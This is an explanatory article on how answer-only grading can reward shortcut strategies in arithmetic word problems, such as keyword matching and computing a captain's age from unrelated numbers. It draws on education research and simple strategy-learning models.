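# Shortcut strategies students learn when only final answers are graded

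## How grading answers can favour a method without understanding

A word problem is a mathematics exercise told as a short story. Schools set word problems at every level, largely so that pupils learn to apply arithmetic outside the classroom. Many pupils get them right without working out what the story describes, and researchers in mathematics education have collected cases of this for more than forty years. One suspected cause is grading. When a teacher or a computer program checks only the final number, a pupil who reached it by a trick scores as well as one who understood the question.

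Two pupils can write the same answer to a word problem after solving it in different ways. In an exercise adapted from *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), a review of what makes such exercises hard, Joe has eight marbles and gives five to Tom, and pupils work out how many Joe has left. One pupil imagines Joe's marbles, sees five of them go, and subtracts five from eight to get three. Researchers call this mental picture a situation model. Another pupil picks out the 8 and the 5, notices the word "gives", which went with subtraction in earlier exercises, and writes 8 − 5 = 3. This pupil has used direct translation, which turns numbers and cue words straight into a calculation without picturing the marbles.

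In a slightly different version of the story, Joe has three marbles, Tom gives him some more, and Joe ends up with eight. How many did Tom give him? A pupil with a situation model sees a gap between three and eight and answers 5, while a pupil who takes "more" as a signal to add answers 11.

In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, Hegarty and colleagues (1995) proposed that the two routes separate unsuccessful solvers, who plan from numbers and keywords, from successful ones, who plan from a model of the situation. They compared where the two groups looked in the text and, in a second experiment, how well each group remembered a problem's meaning and its exact wording. Both experiments supported the proposal. But a direct translator would count as successful on a test made up only of problems like the first marble story.

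Direct translation is therefore a shortcut strategy, a method that yields accepted answers on familiar tasks without using the meaning of the task. Both marble stories are standard problems, which a pupil can solve by a straightforward calculation with the given numbers. Shortcuts often succeed on such problems, as Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. In a realistic problem, the obvious calculation gives a wrong or absurd answer unless the solver also uses facts about the world. In their example, a man buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants planks of 1 metre. Four times 2.5 is 10, but he gets only 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre planks and the half-metre offcuts can't be joined. If he had bought four 2.5-litre containers of water, the same multiplication would have correctly given the number of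 one-litre bottles he could fill.

An unanswerable problem is one that nobody can solve from the information given, such as "Joe gives Tom five marbles. How many did Tom have to begin with?" Researchers classify these problems differently. *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions* (2025), a study of trainee primary teachers, groups unsolvable problems with problems that contain too much information. The encyclopedia entry *Word Problems in Mathematics Education* (Verschaffel, Depaepe and Van Dooren, 2020) gives the usual definition, which says that a word problem can be answered by applying operations to the numbers in the text. Read strictly, this definition excludes unanswerable problems. The distinction between realistic and unanswerable problems matters for grading because only a realistic problem has a number as its right answer.

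### How credit selects among strategies

Answer-only grading gives credit for the final answer, whatever method produced it. Credit that depends only on the result is called outcome reward, whether the learner is a person or a machine. Process feedback is credit or comment that depends on the reasoning steps, as when a teacher reads a pupil's working and asks why the pupil subtracted.

Suppose a pupil knows several strategies and leans towards whichever has paid best so far. Let V be the pupil's running estimate of what one strategy is worth. After each use of that strategy the estimate changes by a simple rule:

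V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 if the teacher marks the answer right and 0 if not. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate V. If α is 0.1 and V is 0.5, an answer marked right raises V to 0.55 and one marked wrong lowers it to 0.45. If the strategy is right on a share p of the problems, V changes by an average of α(p − V) per use, which is zero only when V equals p. V therefore moves towards p and then fluctuates around it. With α still at 0.1, p at 0.9 and V starting at 0.5, V averages about 0.76 after ten uses and 0.88 after thirty.

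The rule doesn't include the method, so two strategies that earn ticks equally often end up with the same V, even if only one involves understanding the story.

Psychologists built models of this kind to explain how people choose between ways of solving a problem. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, simulated children's arithmetic on a computer. Each strategy had a strength that depended on how fast and accurate it had been, and the chance of choosing it was proportional to its share of the total strength. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory for adults in which each strategy accumulates the payoffs it has earned and people choose in proportion to those totals. A third model, by Erev and Barron, is closest to the rule above. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, write its update as αr + (1 − α)V, which is the same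 expression with the brackets multiplied out. In Rieskamp and Otto's model, a wrong answer that earns nothing leaves a strategy's total unchanged, whereas it would lower an average, so an old habit fades only as another strategy's total overtakes it.

There is decent evidence that feedback on answers alone can move people between strategies. Lieder and Griffiths describe an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto had adults make 168 choices between investments, with feedback. People could go by the single most informative clue or weigh all the clues. In one environment, the single-clue strategy was right about 92% of the time and weighing all the clues was right 58% of the time. In the other, these figures were reversed. People gradually used the single-clue strategy more in the first environment and less in the second.

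People also seem to learn shortcuts through experience more than foresight. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalysed an experiment in which 24 people paid a penny for each of up to six clues and earned 7 pence for a correct choice. Buying every clue left at most a penny, while guessing blindly earned 3.5 pence on average, so anyone who worked this out beforehand would have bought few clues from the start. In the fitted model, the average participant began with a slight preference, 59 to 41, for combining clues and became more frugal over the trials.

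These participants were adults choosing shares, not children doing schoolwork. Siegler's own experiment is closer to that case. Four- and five-year-olds who added by counting everything from one were given sums such as 24 + 3, where that method is laborious and counting up from the larger number is easy. Within two sessions, their use of the easier method rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted at all, and they kept using it when they went back to ordinary sums. The study had only nine children, and the method they moved to was sound, but they moved to it when the set of problems changed.

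### A worked example

Siegler's model takes speed into account because effort matters to children. Rieskamp traces the general idea to Beach and Mitchell, who argued in 1978 that people choose the strategy whose benefits most exceed its costs. Lieder and Griffiths likewise define the value of a strategy as its expected reward minus the cost of the time it takes. The update rule can include effort by replacing r with r − c, where c is the effort of using the strategy once, in the same units as a tick. V then settles near p − c.

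The numbers in this table are invented. Direct translation nearly always works on the problems in the practice set. The changed set replaces half of those problems with ones on which direct translation always fails. A pupil who builds a situation model does equally well on both sets.

| Strategy | Effort cost | Right on practice set | Net worth | Right on changed set | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
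| Shortcut | 0.05 | 90% | 0.85 | 45% | 0.40 |
| Situation model | 0.20 | 92% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.72 |

On the practice set the shortcut is the less accurate method and still comes out ahead, because the two extra points of accuracy from modelling cost fifteen points of effort. On the changed set it falls far behind. In general, with S for the shortcut and M for modelling, the shortcut wins when

p_S − c_S > p_M − c_M

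or, put another way, when the accuracy a pupil gives up by using it is smaller than the effort it saves. With these costs the break-even point is an accuracy of 77%. A teacher would not have to replace half the problems to reach it, since swapping a little over one in seven for problems that defeat the shortcut would do.

By the same inequality, the result also reverses if the practice set stays the same but a right number without a sound explanation earns only half a mark. If users of the shortcut cannot supply the explanation, they average 0.45 of a mark per problem and net 0.40, the same as on the changed set. Answer-only grading favours the shortcut only when the problems are ones on which the shortcut works, so changing either the grading or the problems can remove the advantage. This makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible in a classroom where both have been in place for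 years.

Many practice sets contain no unanswerable problems, so a pupil who always gives a number can do as well as one who first checks whether each question has an answer. Suppose a share u of the problems is unanswerable, the careful pupil spots a fraction d of those and earns a mark for saying so, and the effort of checking is equivalent to losing k marks per problem. If the careful pupil never rejects a good problem, checking gains u × d − k marks per problem. When u is zero, the gain is −k, and the habit of always giving a number never loses the pupil a mark, however long the pupil practises and however strictly the teacher marks. With k at 0.02 and d at 0.8 (invented figures again), checking is worthwhile once more than one problem in forty is unanswerable.

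Real problem sets look more like the practice set than the changed one. Daroczy and colleagues report that textbooks generally give pupils the impression that every word problem has a solution and that every number in it matters. In *Analyzing arithmetic word problems*, Kilienė (2024) examined how often different types of problem occur in Lithuanian primary textbooks and found little variety. Countries differ, however. *Pedagoška vizija / A Pedagogical Vision* describes a comparison of Singaporean and Spanish textbooks in which the Singaporean ones emphasised representing the situation and understanding its mathematical structure.

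The example is too simple in giving each strategy a single V, as if pupils learned only what works on average. Lieder and Griffiths had 100 adults make 100 choices each between companies applying for a loan. Half the choices favoured the single-clue strategy and half favoured weighing everything up, so anyone who stuck to one of the two would have been right half the time. Participants' choices matched the suitable strategy on 76% of trials, improving from 70% in the first ten to 80% in the last ten. The more natural reading is that people keep separate estimates for kinds of problem they can tell apart, though Lieder and Griffiths allow that some participants may have had a single method that handled both kinds of choice. If people do keep separate estimates, a pupil can go on using direct translation for school exercises while reasoning sensibly about change in a shop, and trick questions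 with a recognisable look may teach pupils little beyond how to recognise them.

### What would show that grading caused the shortcut

The arithmetic shows that answer-only grading could favour a shortcut. Showing that it did in a particular case requires evidence that the shortcut earned credit, that the credit made the shortcut more common, and that a different way of giving credit would have led to a different result.

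Checking whether a shortcut earned credit is easier than showing that the credit made students use it more often. To check the first, a researcher can apply the shortcut mechanically to the problems in a textbook or test and count the right answers, as researchers have done for keywords. Showing the second takes observations over time, which a single test cannot provide. It also takes some way of seeing the method, since a student may write 8 − 5 = 3 by using the shortcut or by understanding the problem. Rieskamp makes the same point about experiments on adults, where researchers cannot observe a strategy directly and have to infer it from a pattern of choices.

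Testing the claim about different credit requires a comparison, ideally between groups who get the same teaching and problems and differ only in what earns marks. Such comparisons are rare in classrooms, but developers who train language models on final answers can arrange them more easily because they set the reward themselves.

Without such a comparison, other explanations fit the same behaviour. The update rule covers only how a pupil chooses among strategies they already have, and pupils can discover new ones without being prompted by marks. In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler (1998) describe a simulated child that discovered new ways of adding without having experienced failure.

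Pupils may use a shortcut because someone taught it to them. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes a first-year teacher near Providence who had been trained, like her pupils, to focus on words such as "and", "more" and "total". Pupils may also misread the text, which would explain why, as Daroczy and colleagues report, children do better on some problems when the wording spells out how the quantities are related. Or they may be following classroom expectations. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that pupils can know an answer is absurd and still give it because a mathematics lesson seems to call for a number. The French researcher Guy Brousseau called such unspoken expectations the didactic contract.

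Grading could play a part in each of these explanations. A teacher may teach keywords because they score well on tests, and pupils may expect every question to have a numerical answer after years of getting ticks for numbers. But the explanations differ in what should happen if only the marking changes. A pupil who answers 11 to the second marble story because the sentence is confusing will probably keep doing so until someone helps with the reading. A pupil who adds because adding has usually earned marks should start to do something else once it no longer does, though perhaps not quickly. In Rieskamp's model, someone whose initial preference splits 15 to 3 between two strategies has to succeed at least twelve times with the less preferred one before the two preferences are equal.

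## The keyword strategy in arithmetic word problems

The keyword strategy is the simplest form of direct translation. A pupil picks the operation from a single word, typically adding for "more" or "total" and subtracting for "less" or "left". *Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education* (2016), a study of Dutch sixth-graders, contains two shopping problems with the same numbers, and the strategy gives the right answer to only one of them.

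In both problems, a bottle of olive oil costs 7 euros at the grocery store, and the pupil has to work out what seven bottles cost at the supermarket. In the first problem, a bottle costs 2 euros more at the supermarket than at the grocery store. A pupil using keywords sees "more", adds 7 and 2, and gets 9 euros a bottle. The pupil then gets 63 euros for seven bottles, which is correct.

In the second problem, the sentence after the grocery store's price is "That is 2 euro more than at the supermarket." The pupil sees the same numbers and the same word, "more," and gets 63 again. But "that" refers to the grocery store's price, so the supermarket charges 2 euros less, or 5 euros a bottle, and seven bottles cost 35 euros. The pupil's mistake was choosing to add, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal it.

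Researchers call the first problem consistent, because its cue word suggests the right operation, and the second inconsistent, because its cue word suggests the wrong one. Replacing "more" with "less" produces another such pair.

| How the problem compares the prices | Supermarket price | Right answer | Keyword answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the supermarket it costs 2 euros more | 9 | 63 | 63 |
| That is 2 euros more than at the supermarket | 5 | 35 | 63 |
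| At the supermarket it costs 2 euros less | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| That is 2 euros less than at the supermarket | 9 | 63 | 35 |

On a test with equal numbers of all four problem types, the keyword strategy would be right half the time, the same as guessing whether to add or subtract. On a worksheet with only consistent problems, it would always be right.

### The consistency effect

People tend to do worse on inconsistent problems than on consistent ones, a pattern now known as the consistency effect. Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues (2020), in *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, trace the idea to work by Lewis and Mayer in 1987. Lewis and Mayer found that solvers reversed the operation more often on inconsistent problems, adding where they should have subtracted or vice versa. Their solvers also found it harder to turn "less than" into an addition than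 to turn "more than" into a subtraction.

The Dutch study measured the size of the effect in 80 children from eight schools. Each child solved eight problems like the olive-oil ones, two in each of the four wordings. The researchers rotated the wordings so that each story appeared equally often in every version. The children averaged 3.60 out of 4 (90%) on the consistent problems and 2.96 out of 4 (74%) on the inconsistent ones.

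If every pupil had followed the cue word every time, the score on inconsistent problems would have been close to zero. To estimate roughly how common the strategy was, suppose pupils followed the cue word in a share q of attempts, and would solve 90% of consistent problems whether or not they followed it. The score on inconsistent problems would then be 0.90 × (1 − q), which equals 0.74 when q is about 0.18. On these assumptions, pupils followed the cue word in a little under one in five attempts.

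Even that may be too high, because inconsistent problems are also harder to read. The pupil has to work out what "that" refers to and then reverse the comparison. The Dutch results give some evidence that this matters. The researchers divided the pupils at the midpoint of their scores on a national mathematics test. The lower half did worse on inconsistent problems whether the word was "more" or "less", as keyword use would predict. The upper half did well when "more" called for subtraction but had trouble when "less" called for addition, whereas a pupil who simply matched words to operations would fail on both. Within the upper half, better readers had less trouble with these addition problems (a correlation of −0.40), and the researchers concluded that schools should teach more reading comprehension alongside word problems.

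Wrong answers alone don't show how solvers reached them, so Hegarty and colleagues tracked undergraduates' eyes as they read. According to *Inhibition Is Key*, Jaffe's (2024) doctoral dissertation reviewing this research, unsuccessful solvers spent more time looking at the numbers and at relational words such as "more", while successful solvers spent more time on the story. In the memory experiment, unsuccessful solvers were more likely to recall the cue word correctly but get the relation backwards. This is the most direct evidence that some people plan from keywords, but the Dutch researchers point out that such studies classified solvers as successful or unsuccessful by their results on the same task being studied. Looking at the numbers also isn't in itself a sign of a shortcut. *Can't help processing numbers with text*, a more recent eye-tracking study, found that solvers in general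 begin processing the numbers while they are still reading.

To test whether the effect persists into adulthood, Jaffe had 105 undergraduates at the University of Maryland solve 75 problems in their heads. Some of the problems included an unnecessary number. On those without one, participants got 93.4% of the consistent problems and 82.3% of the inconsistent ones right, and they took about 22 seconds on a consistent problem and 26 on an inconsistent one. Their mistakes on consistent problems were mostly slips in calculation, while on inconsistent problems they more often chose the operation that the cue word suggested.

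The drop in accuracy on inconsistent problems varied widely between people. Jaffe used a statistical method to group participants with similar scores. The largest group, 67 people, dropped only about 4 percentage points. A second group of 33 fell from 92% to 71%, and the remaining five people fell from 75% to 32%. The 38 people in the two weaker groups account for about three-quarters of the overall gap. Some of the contrast between groups is built in because the method formed them from these same scores, but the extra mistakes were clearly not spread evenly across participants.

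In another task, participants judged whether a proposed answer to an inconsistent problem was right. They took 7.2 seconds after a consistent problem and 6.3 seconds after a problem with no cue word. Jaffe's explanation is that people associate "more" with adding and have to suppress that association, which takes longer when it has just worked. The effect on accuracy was too small to be reliable. Once Jaffe had controlled for other mental abilities, this measure of suppression predicted who would choose the wrong operation only on inconsistent problems that also contained an unneeded number, not on ordinary ones.

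Not every study of adults finds the effect. Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues mention a study by Verschaffel and colleagues in which children showed the effect on one-step comparison problems but adults did not. Hegarty and colleagues used two-step problems, and even the solvers who got them right were slower on the inconsistent ones. Perhaps adults can easily correct for a misleading word unless they have something else to keep in mind.

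Daroczy, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathematics Anxiety-Complexity Effect in Word Problems*, provide some support for this. They gave 129 adults 48 one-step problems online, half of them inconsistent. In one, a thief has stolen 54 diamonds, the police recover 28, and the solver has to work out how many are still missing. "Recover" suggests a gain, but the solver needs to subtract. People with more mathematics anxiety did worse overall, and the gap was wider on problems with misleading words but not on problems with harder arithmetic. A common theory is that worry takes up working memory, which would leave less for building a situation model and make a shortcut more tempting. The study may have missed the heaviest users of keywords, because it excluded 16 people who scored below 50%, and anyone who always followed the cue words would have scored 50% at best.

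*How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance* (Hardy, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examined the equations that 112 American third-graders wrote for four problems containing the word "more", two consistent and two inconsistent. Equations are more useful than answers here because a pupil who writes 7 − 2 and then miscalculates has still chosen the right operation. Most pupils wrote correct equations for the consistent problems, and fewer did for the inconsistent ones. Pupils with difficulties in mathematics did worst on the inconsistent problems, especially if they were also learning in a second language.

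That last result has two possible explanations. Pupils who struggle with the language of a problem may rely on the one word they recognise, or they may try to read the whole sentence and misunderstand it. Both lead to the same wrong equation, so the equations can't show which is more common.

### How often keywords work

Most laboratory experiments balance consistent and inconsistent problems. At school, the strategy's success rate depends on the mix of problems pupils meet, and it seems to differ greatly between textbooks and tests.

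The best count of how often keywords work on tests comes from a 2022 analysis by Sarah Powell of the University of Texas at Austin and her colleagues, described in *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students* (Schwartz, 2023). They examined more than 200 elementary and middle school word problems from PARCC and Smarter Balanced, two test programmes that American states have used to meet federal requirements. Keywords led to the right operation less than half the time on single-step problems and less than 10% of the time on multi-step ones.

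The drop for multi-step problems isn't surprising. Even if a keyword were right 45% of the time at each step, and the steps were independent, the strategy would get both steps of a two-step problem right only about 20% of the time. Some problems contain no keywords, and in many others a keyword helps with only one step. In the olive-oil problem, "more" may help with the price of a bottle, but it gives no reason to multiply by seven.

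The strategy appears to work much better on textbook problems. Jaffe credits Verschaffel and colleagues (2000) with finding that keywords would solve over 90% of them. Jaffe describes this second-hand figure once as the share that keywords alone would solve, and once as the share that a pupil would solve by relying on learned associations, among which Jaffe includes the belief that every number in a problem must be used. In their 2015 review of word problems, Daroczy and colleagues likewise report that the standard phrases and keywords in textbooks are highly correlated with correct solutions. Alan Schoenfeld, an American researcher in mathematics education, is often credited with finding that keywords solved about 97% of the problems in one textbook series, but that figure is unconfirmed.

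If the textbook figure is roughly right, using keywords would give the correct answer on about nine in ten exercises. That is above the 77% break-even point in the earlier worked example, but the rates on the state tests are far below it. So a pupil could learn from daily practice that keywords work and then lose marks by using them in the test.

The test does little to correct the habit because it comes rarely and gives little feedback on single problems. A pupil whose estimate of the strategy's worth has settled at 0.9 might sit a test of 20 problems on which keywords work 30% of the time. If the pupil saw a tick or a cross after each problem, the update rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the estimate to about 0.37 by the end. But a state test usually produces an overall score some weeks later, from which the pupil can't tell which method failed on which problem. The estimate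 stays near 0.9, and the next day's exercises reinforce it. Even after a test with full feedback, 20 ordinary textbook exercises would bring the estimate back to about 0.84.

This comparison has weaknesses. The textbook figure dates from 2000 and the test figure from 2022, and some publishers have revised their books in the meantime. Powell and her colleagues counted how often keywords gave the right operation, which isn't quite the same as counting right answers. Nobody has shown that the pupils who sat these tests had learned from books like the ones in the older count.

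A comparison of American and Chinese textbooks gives better evidence that practice problems matter. According to Jaffe, Xin (2007) found that American books contained significantly more consistent problems than inconsistent ones, while Chinese books had a more even balance. American middle-school pupils did worse on inconsistent problems than Chinese pupils who had used the more balanced books. The two countries' schools differ in many other ways, so the textbooks may not be the cause. If they are, a more even mix of problems may weaken the keyword strategy without any change in marking.

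Some classroom practice is even narrower than the textbooks. The Hechinger Report describes teachers of the youngest grades handing out worksheets that repeat a single type of problem. Cassandra Santiago, a first-grade teacher in Rhode Island, had done this herself and came to regard it as a mistake. When every answer on a sheet is a sum, a pupil doesn't even need to find a keyword. Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues included both addition and subtraction in their experiment on adults because they reasoned that if every problem needed the same operation, people would stop reading and just add the numbers.

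### Why teachers teach keywords

Pupils may also look for keywords because their teachers tell them to. In a spring 2025 survey by the research arm of Education Week, an American newspaper for educators, 70% of mathematics teachers said they ask pupils to look for keywords "every time" they solve a word problem (Banerji, 2025, *The Best Ways to Teach Word Problems So All Students Understand*). Most American pupils therefore probably don't discover the strategy alone, by noticing what gets marked right.

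The survey does not show what pupils do with a keyword once they have found it. A teacher who has them underline "fewer than" and then discuss what it means could give the same answer as one who tells them to subtract. But plenty of teaching does tie words to operations. Schwartz found many charts listing the words for each operation on websites where teachers share lessons. Jaffe cites research by Capraro and Joffrion (2006) in which some teachers taught which operation each word stood for and encouraged pupils not to spend time trying to understand the problem.

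Jaffe also interviewed the 105 undergraduates about where they had picked up the idea. Most (88%) said they believed that "more" goes with addition, and 59% remembered seeing a keyword poster in a classroom. Only 23% of those who held the belief traced it to school. The rest gave reasons such as "more" simply meaning adding. People can easily forget where they learned something, so the low figure doesn't rule out teaching. Comparing students by accuracy may give stronger evidence. Of the most accurate group, 55% remembered a poster, compared with 66% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap would probably be clearer if posters were the main cause of the mistakes, but this comparison also relies on childhood memories.

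Children also seem to learn part of the strategy before they start school. Jaffe points to studies of conversations at home in which parents and young children used "more" at mealtimes for adding food to a plate. Cindy Cliche, a mathematics coordinator in Tennessee, told Schwartz about a problem for first-graders in which some bunnies are on the grass, three more hop over, and then there are five in total. The children are asked how many bunnies there were to begin with, and nine times out of ten, in Cliche's experience, they answer eight. They may be responding to "total", or they may be adding the only two numbers they can see.

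So teaching probably strengthens an association that everyday language has already started. Grading may still play a role, because teachers also respond to what earns marks. In Edutopia's *Rescuing Middle School Math Students From Keyword Traps* (2026), a teacher recalls strongly supporting keywords when mathematics tests focused mainly on computation. At that time, it made sense to tell pupils that "left" implied subtraction. In the teacher's example, Jaylen had $18, spent some and had $5 left, and the keyword correctly leads to 18 − 5.

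A more explicit case of teaching keywords to improve grades comes from the training of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. Hendel (2023), in *Actuarial Teaching Conference*, recommends a keyword technique for verbal exam problems because it could save some students from failing and raise others from a C to a B. These students are adults preparing for professional exams, and Hendel acknowledges that keywords are controversial in elementary schools.

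Test pressure is a less convincing explanation in American elementary schools. Tamisha Thompson, an instructional coach in Massachusetts, told Schwartz that standardised tests drive what schools teach, and Powell estimated that 30% to 50% of the mathematics items on such tests are word problems. A school that wanted higher scores on those items would have good reason to drop keywords, which did badly in Powell's count. If teachers adopted keywords because of the tests, many must have been mistaken about what the tests contain, or have kept using a method that suited older ones.

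Teachers may instead be judging by the work they see every day. According to The Hechinger Report, keywords help pupils in the youngest grades choose between adding and subtracting more than half the time, and the multi-step problems on which keywords don't work start to appear in second and third grade. American federal testing also begins in third grade, so a kindergarten teacher never marks the problems on which a pupil's habit later fails. Kindergarten teachers "are teaching 5-year-olds, not 9-year-olds," Powell told The Hechinger Report. Word problems are also hard to teach. In the 2025 survey, about a third of mathematics teachers found multi-step problems very challenging to teach, and 14% didn't teach them. Natalia Molina, the first-year teacher near Providence, had weaker readers who were overwhelmed by the text, and a short list of keywords at least gives such pupils a way to start.

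One can reasonably defend the keyword strategy because cue words carry information, which is partly why clearer wording helps children. The 2015 review by Daroczy and colleagues gives the example of five marbles, two of which belong to Mary. Children find it easier to work out how many belong to John if the problem also says that the rest are his. A beginner who can't yet hold the whole story in mind might do well to look for such phrases, and could learn to read more carefully later.

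The marble example supports the defence less than it seems to. "The rest belong to John" helps because it shows how John's marbles and Mary's are related, but a child has to understand the sentence to see this, and the keyword strategy doesn't require understanding. Powell accepts that discussing mathematical vocabulary is useful. She objects to using words as signals for operations, because "there is no single word that means an operation." In one of the problems that confused Molina's second-graders, Sally spends $86 on groceries and $39 on clothing, and pupils have to find how much more she spent on groceries. "And" and "more" both suggest adding, which gives $125 instead of $47.

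First graders who have to choose only between adding and subtracting will be right about half the time by guessing, so a success rate of "more than half" could reflect a real advantage over guessing or almost none. Powell and Fuchs (2018), in *Effective Word-Problem Instruction*, list eight common keywords, each with a problem in which it leads to a wrong answer, and conclude that no evidence supports teaching pupils to link keywords to operations.

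The defence also assumes that pupils will drop the habit once they can read better. Many do learn to override it, as the largest group in Jaffe's experiment shows. But half of Jaffe's undergraduates, who had been solving word problems since primary school, said they found it hard to suppress the link between "more" and adding when a problem contradicted it.

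## The captain's-age problem

The keyword strategy depends on a cue word, but many pupils also calculate when a story contains no cue word and its question has no answer. The best-known example began as a joke in an 1841 letter from the future novelist Gustave Flaubert to his sister Caroline, who was studying geometry and trigonometry. He described a ship of 200 tons that had left Boston for Le Havre with a cargo of cotton. It had a broken mainmast, a cabin boy on deck and twelve passengers, and the clock showed a quarter past three on a May afternoon. Flaubert then asked how old the captain was.

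About 140 years later, French researchers gave schoolchildren a shorter version, and most of the children worked out an age.

### The Grenoble study

*Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980) is by the primary-school team at the IREM in Grenoble, an institute for research on mathematics teaching. The team writes that its members had all been sure that children consider whether the information in a problem fits the question. To check, one member told 97 pupils that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six pupils (78%) used the numbers to give one.

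Later accounts often change the details. *I added the numbers, it's math!* (Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss, 2018) quotes the problem with 20 sheep and 6 goats, and *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine* (Vlassis and Demonty, 2015) with 26 goats and 10 sheep. Oxford University Press's *The word on arithmetic* describes the pupils as first- and second-graders, but they were in CE1 and CE2, the second and third years of French primary school. *Wie alt ist der Kapitän?*, a German poster from the Institut für Erforschung und Entwicklung des Mathematikunterrichts, states that all 76 answered 36, but the original article doesn't give their answers.

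The team then wrote six more problems of the same kind. In one, the speaker has 4 lollipops and 9 caramels, and pupils have to find the age of the speaker's father. The team had 289 pupils in thirteen classes answer in writing and asked them after each problem what they thought of it. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* gives the counts.

| Response | School years 2–3 (171 pupils) | School years 4–5 (118 pupils) |
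|---|---|---|
| Gave an age without expressing doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said the question couldn't be answered | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Made an estimate that ignored the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Left the page blank | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

In total, 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones gave an age. The team's summary puts these figures at about three-quarters and about a third, which seems to leave out the doubters in the younger group but include them in the older one.

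In a class of 28, nine pupils said they couldn't solve one absurd problem but worked out an answer to the next. In the first, they had to find a captain's age from a story about a boat with 36 sheep, 10 of which fall into the water. In the second, they had to find a teacher's age from a description of a classroom with seven rows of four tables. A boy called Peter, who calculated that the teacher was 28, found the second problem less silly than the first. The obvious calculations give believable ages for both, 26 and 28, so the size of the answer doesn't explain the difference. Peter and a classmate had objected that the first problem started with sheep and then switched to a captain. The second has no such switch, since a teacher belongs in a classroom. These pupils were reading the story, but they seem to have checked only whether its parts went together.

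The team suspected that textbooks played a part, but didn't discuss marks. One real exercise said that French armies had won 624 victories in 26 years and asked how many they had won each year. In another, a boy 1.60 metres tall has to put a nail in a wall at a height of 2.45 metres. He climbs on a table, which brings his head level with the spot, and the pupil calculates the table's height. Children who do many such exercises get practice in accepting odd stories.

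Stella Baruk, a mathematics teacher in France who had worked with pupils failing at school, named a 1985 book about mistakes in mathematics after the captain's age. The book helped spread the result abroad, and the German poster cites its 1989 translation for the Grenoble figures.

### The shepherd's age

Many American teachers know a version of the problem in which a flock has 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and pupils have to say how old the shepherd is. Robert Kaplinsky, an American mathematics educator, traces this version to a 1986 conference paper by the Swiss education researcher Kurt Reusser. But the Grenoble team had already used a shepherd with the same numbers of sheep and dogs in 1980, so Reusser's question probably came from theirs. Katherine Merseth popularised the shepherd problem in a 1993 essay, reporting that three out of four schoolchildren would give a number.

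Kaplinsky asked 32 eighth-graders the question and also found that three-quarters of them (24) gave a number. The Colorado Department of Education uses his video to illustrate the "suspension of sense-making", Alan Schoenfeld's phrase for doing school mathematics as if it doesn't have to make sense.

The pupils favored division. Twelve divided 125 by 5 and got 25, and four more tried to divide but got it wrong. Two added, two subtracted, and four said they had guessed. Nobody multiplied, which would have given 625 as the shepherd's age.

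Many of them may have chosen division because the result looked like an age. A French pupil in the fourth year of primary school had told the Grenoble team that adding gave 130, which was a bit big, and subtracting gave 120, which was big too. Dividing gave 25, which seemed all right, though the pupil wasn't certain it was correct. Zan (2017), in *The crucial role of narrative thought in understanding story problems*, cites a list of shortcuts published by Sowder in 1989 that includes trying every operation and keeping the most reasonable answer. Sowder noted that pupils using these shortcuts would succeed on many, if not most, one-step problems with whole numbers.

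This shortcut is cleverer than following a keyword, because it uses some knowledge of the world. The French pupil knew roughly how old shepherds are and used that to check the answer, but not to check whether the question made sense. One of Kaplinsky's pupils did rely on keywords, but indirectly, dividing because the problem didn't contain "sum", "difference" or "product".

*Warum Kinder Schafe und Ziegen zusammenzählen*, by Spiegel and Selter, describes giving third-graders in Germany four problems of this kind. Every child calculated an answer to every problem, including one about a 27-year-old shepherd with 25 sheep and 10 goats. That problem can be answered, since the text gives the shepherd's age, but Sebastian added all three numbers to get 62, while Dennis added the sheep and subtracted the goats to get 42. Asked to read the text again, Sebastian explained that the goats don't run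 away, while Dennis said that they do.

Children who only felt obliged to give a number could have written 27, the shepherd's stated age, and been right. Those who didn't write 27 must have overlooked the age or believed that they had to calculate something. One child argued that the problem did call for a calculation, because the text would have called the shepherd 27 years young if he were really 27.

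### Pupils who noticed and pupils who didn't

Molina and her colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested whether pupils would calculate less outside a mathematics lesson. They gave ten problems to 48 third- and fourth-graders, about nine years old on average, in two classes of 24 at a bilingual school in Berlin. Five standard problems alternated with five unanswerable ones. In one unanswerable problem, Marko has 150 friends, Lukas has 23, and they give a party together. The question was how many songs they would sing.

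One class took the test during a mathematics lesson, with a cover sheet that showed equations and called it a mathematical test. The other class took it during a language lesson, with puzzle pieces on the cover and the title "problem solving test for students". Both classes had twenty minutes.

Pupils in the mathematics lesson gave arithmetic answers to an average of 2.87 of the five unanswerable problems, compared with 2.33 in the language lesson. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but the study was too small to show whether the type of lesson mattered. The averages and their spread give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 more arithmetic answers in the language lesson to 1.5 more in the mathematics lesson. The researchers compared two existing classes instead of assigning pupils at random, so the two groups may already have differed.

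Before the test, the teacher told the pupils that it wouldn't be graded. They still calculated answers to more than half of the unanswerable problems in the mathematics lesson and nearly half in the language lesson. They can't have done this to earn a mark on the test, but they may have formed the habit over years of marked work. Both classes heard the same announcement, so the study can't show whether grading would have made any difference.

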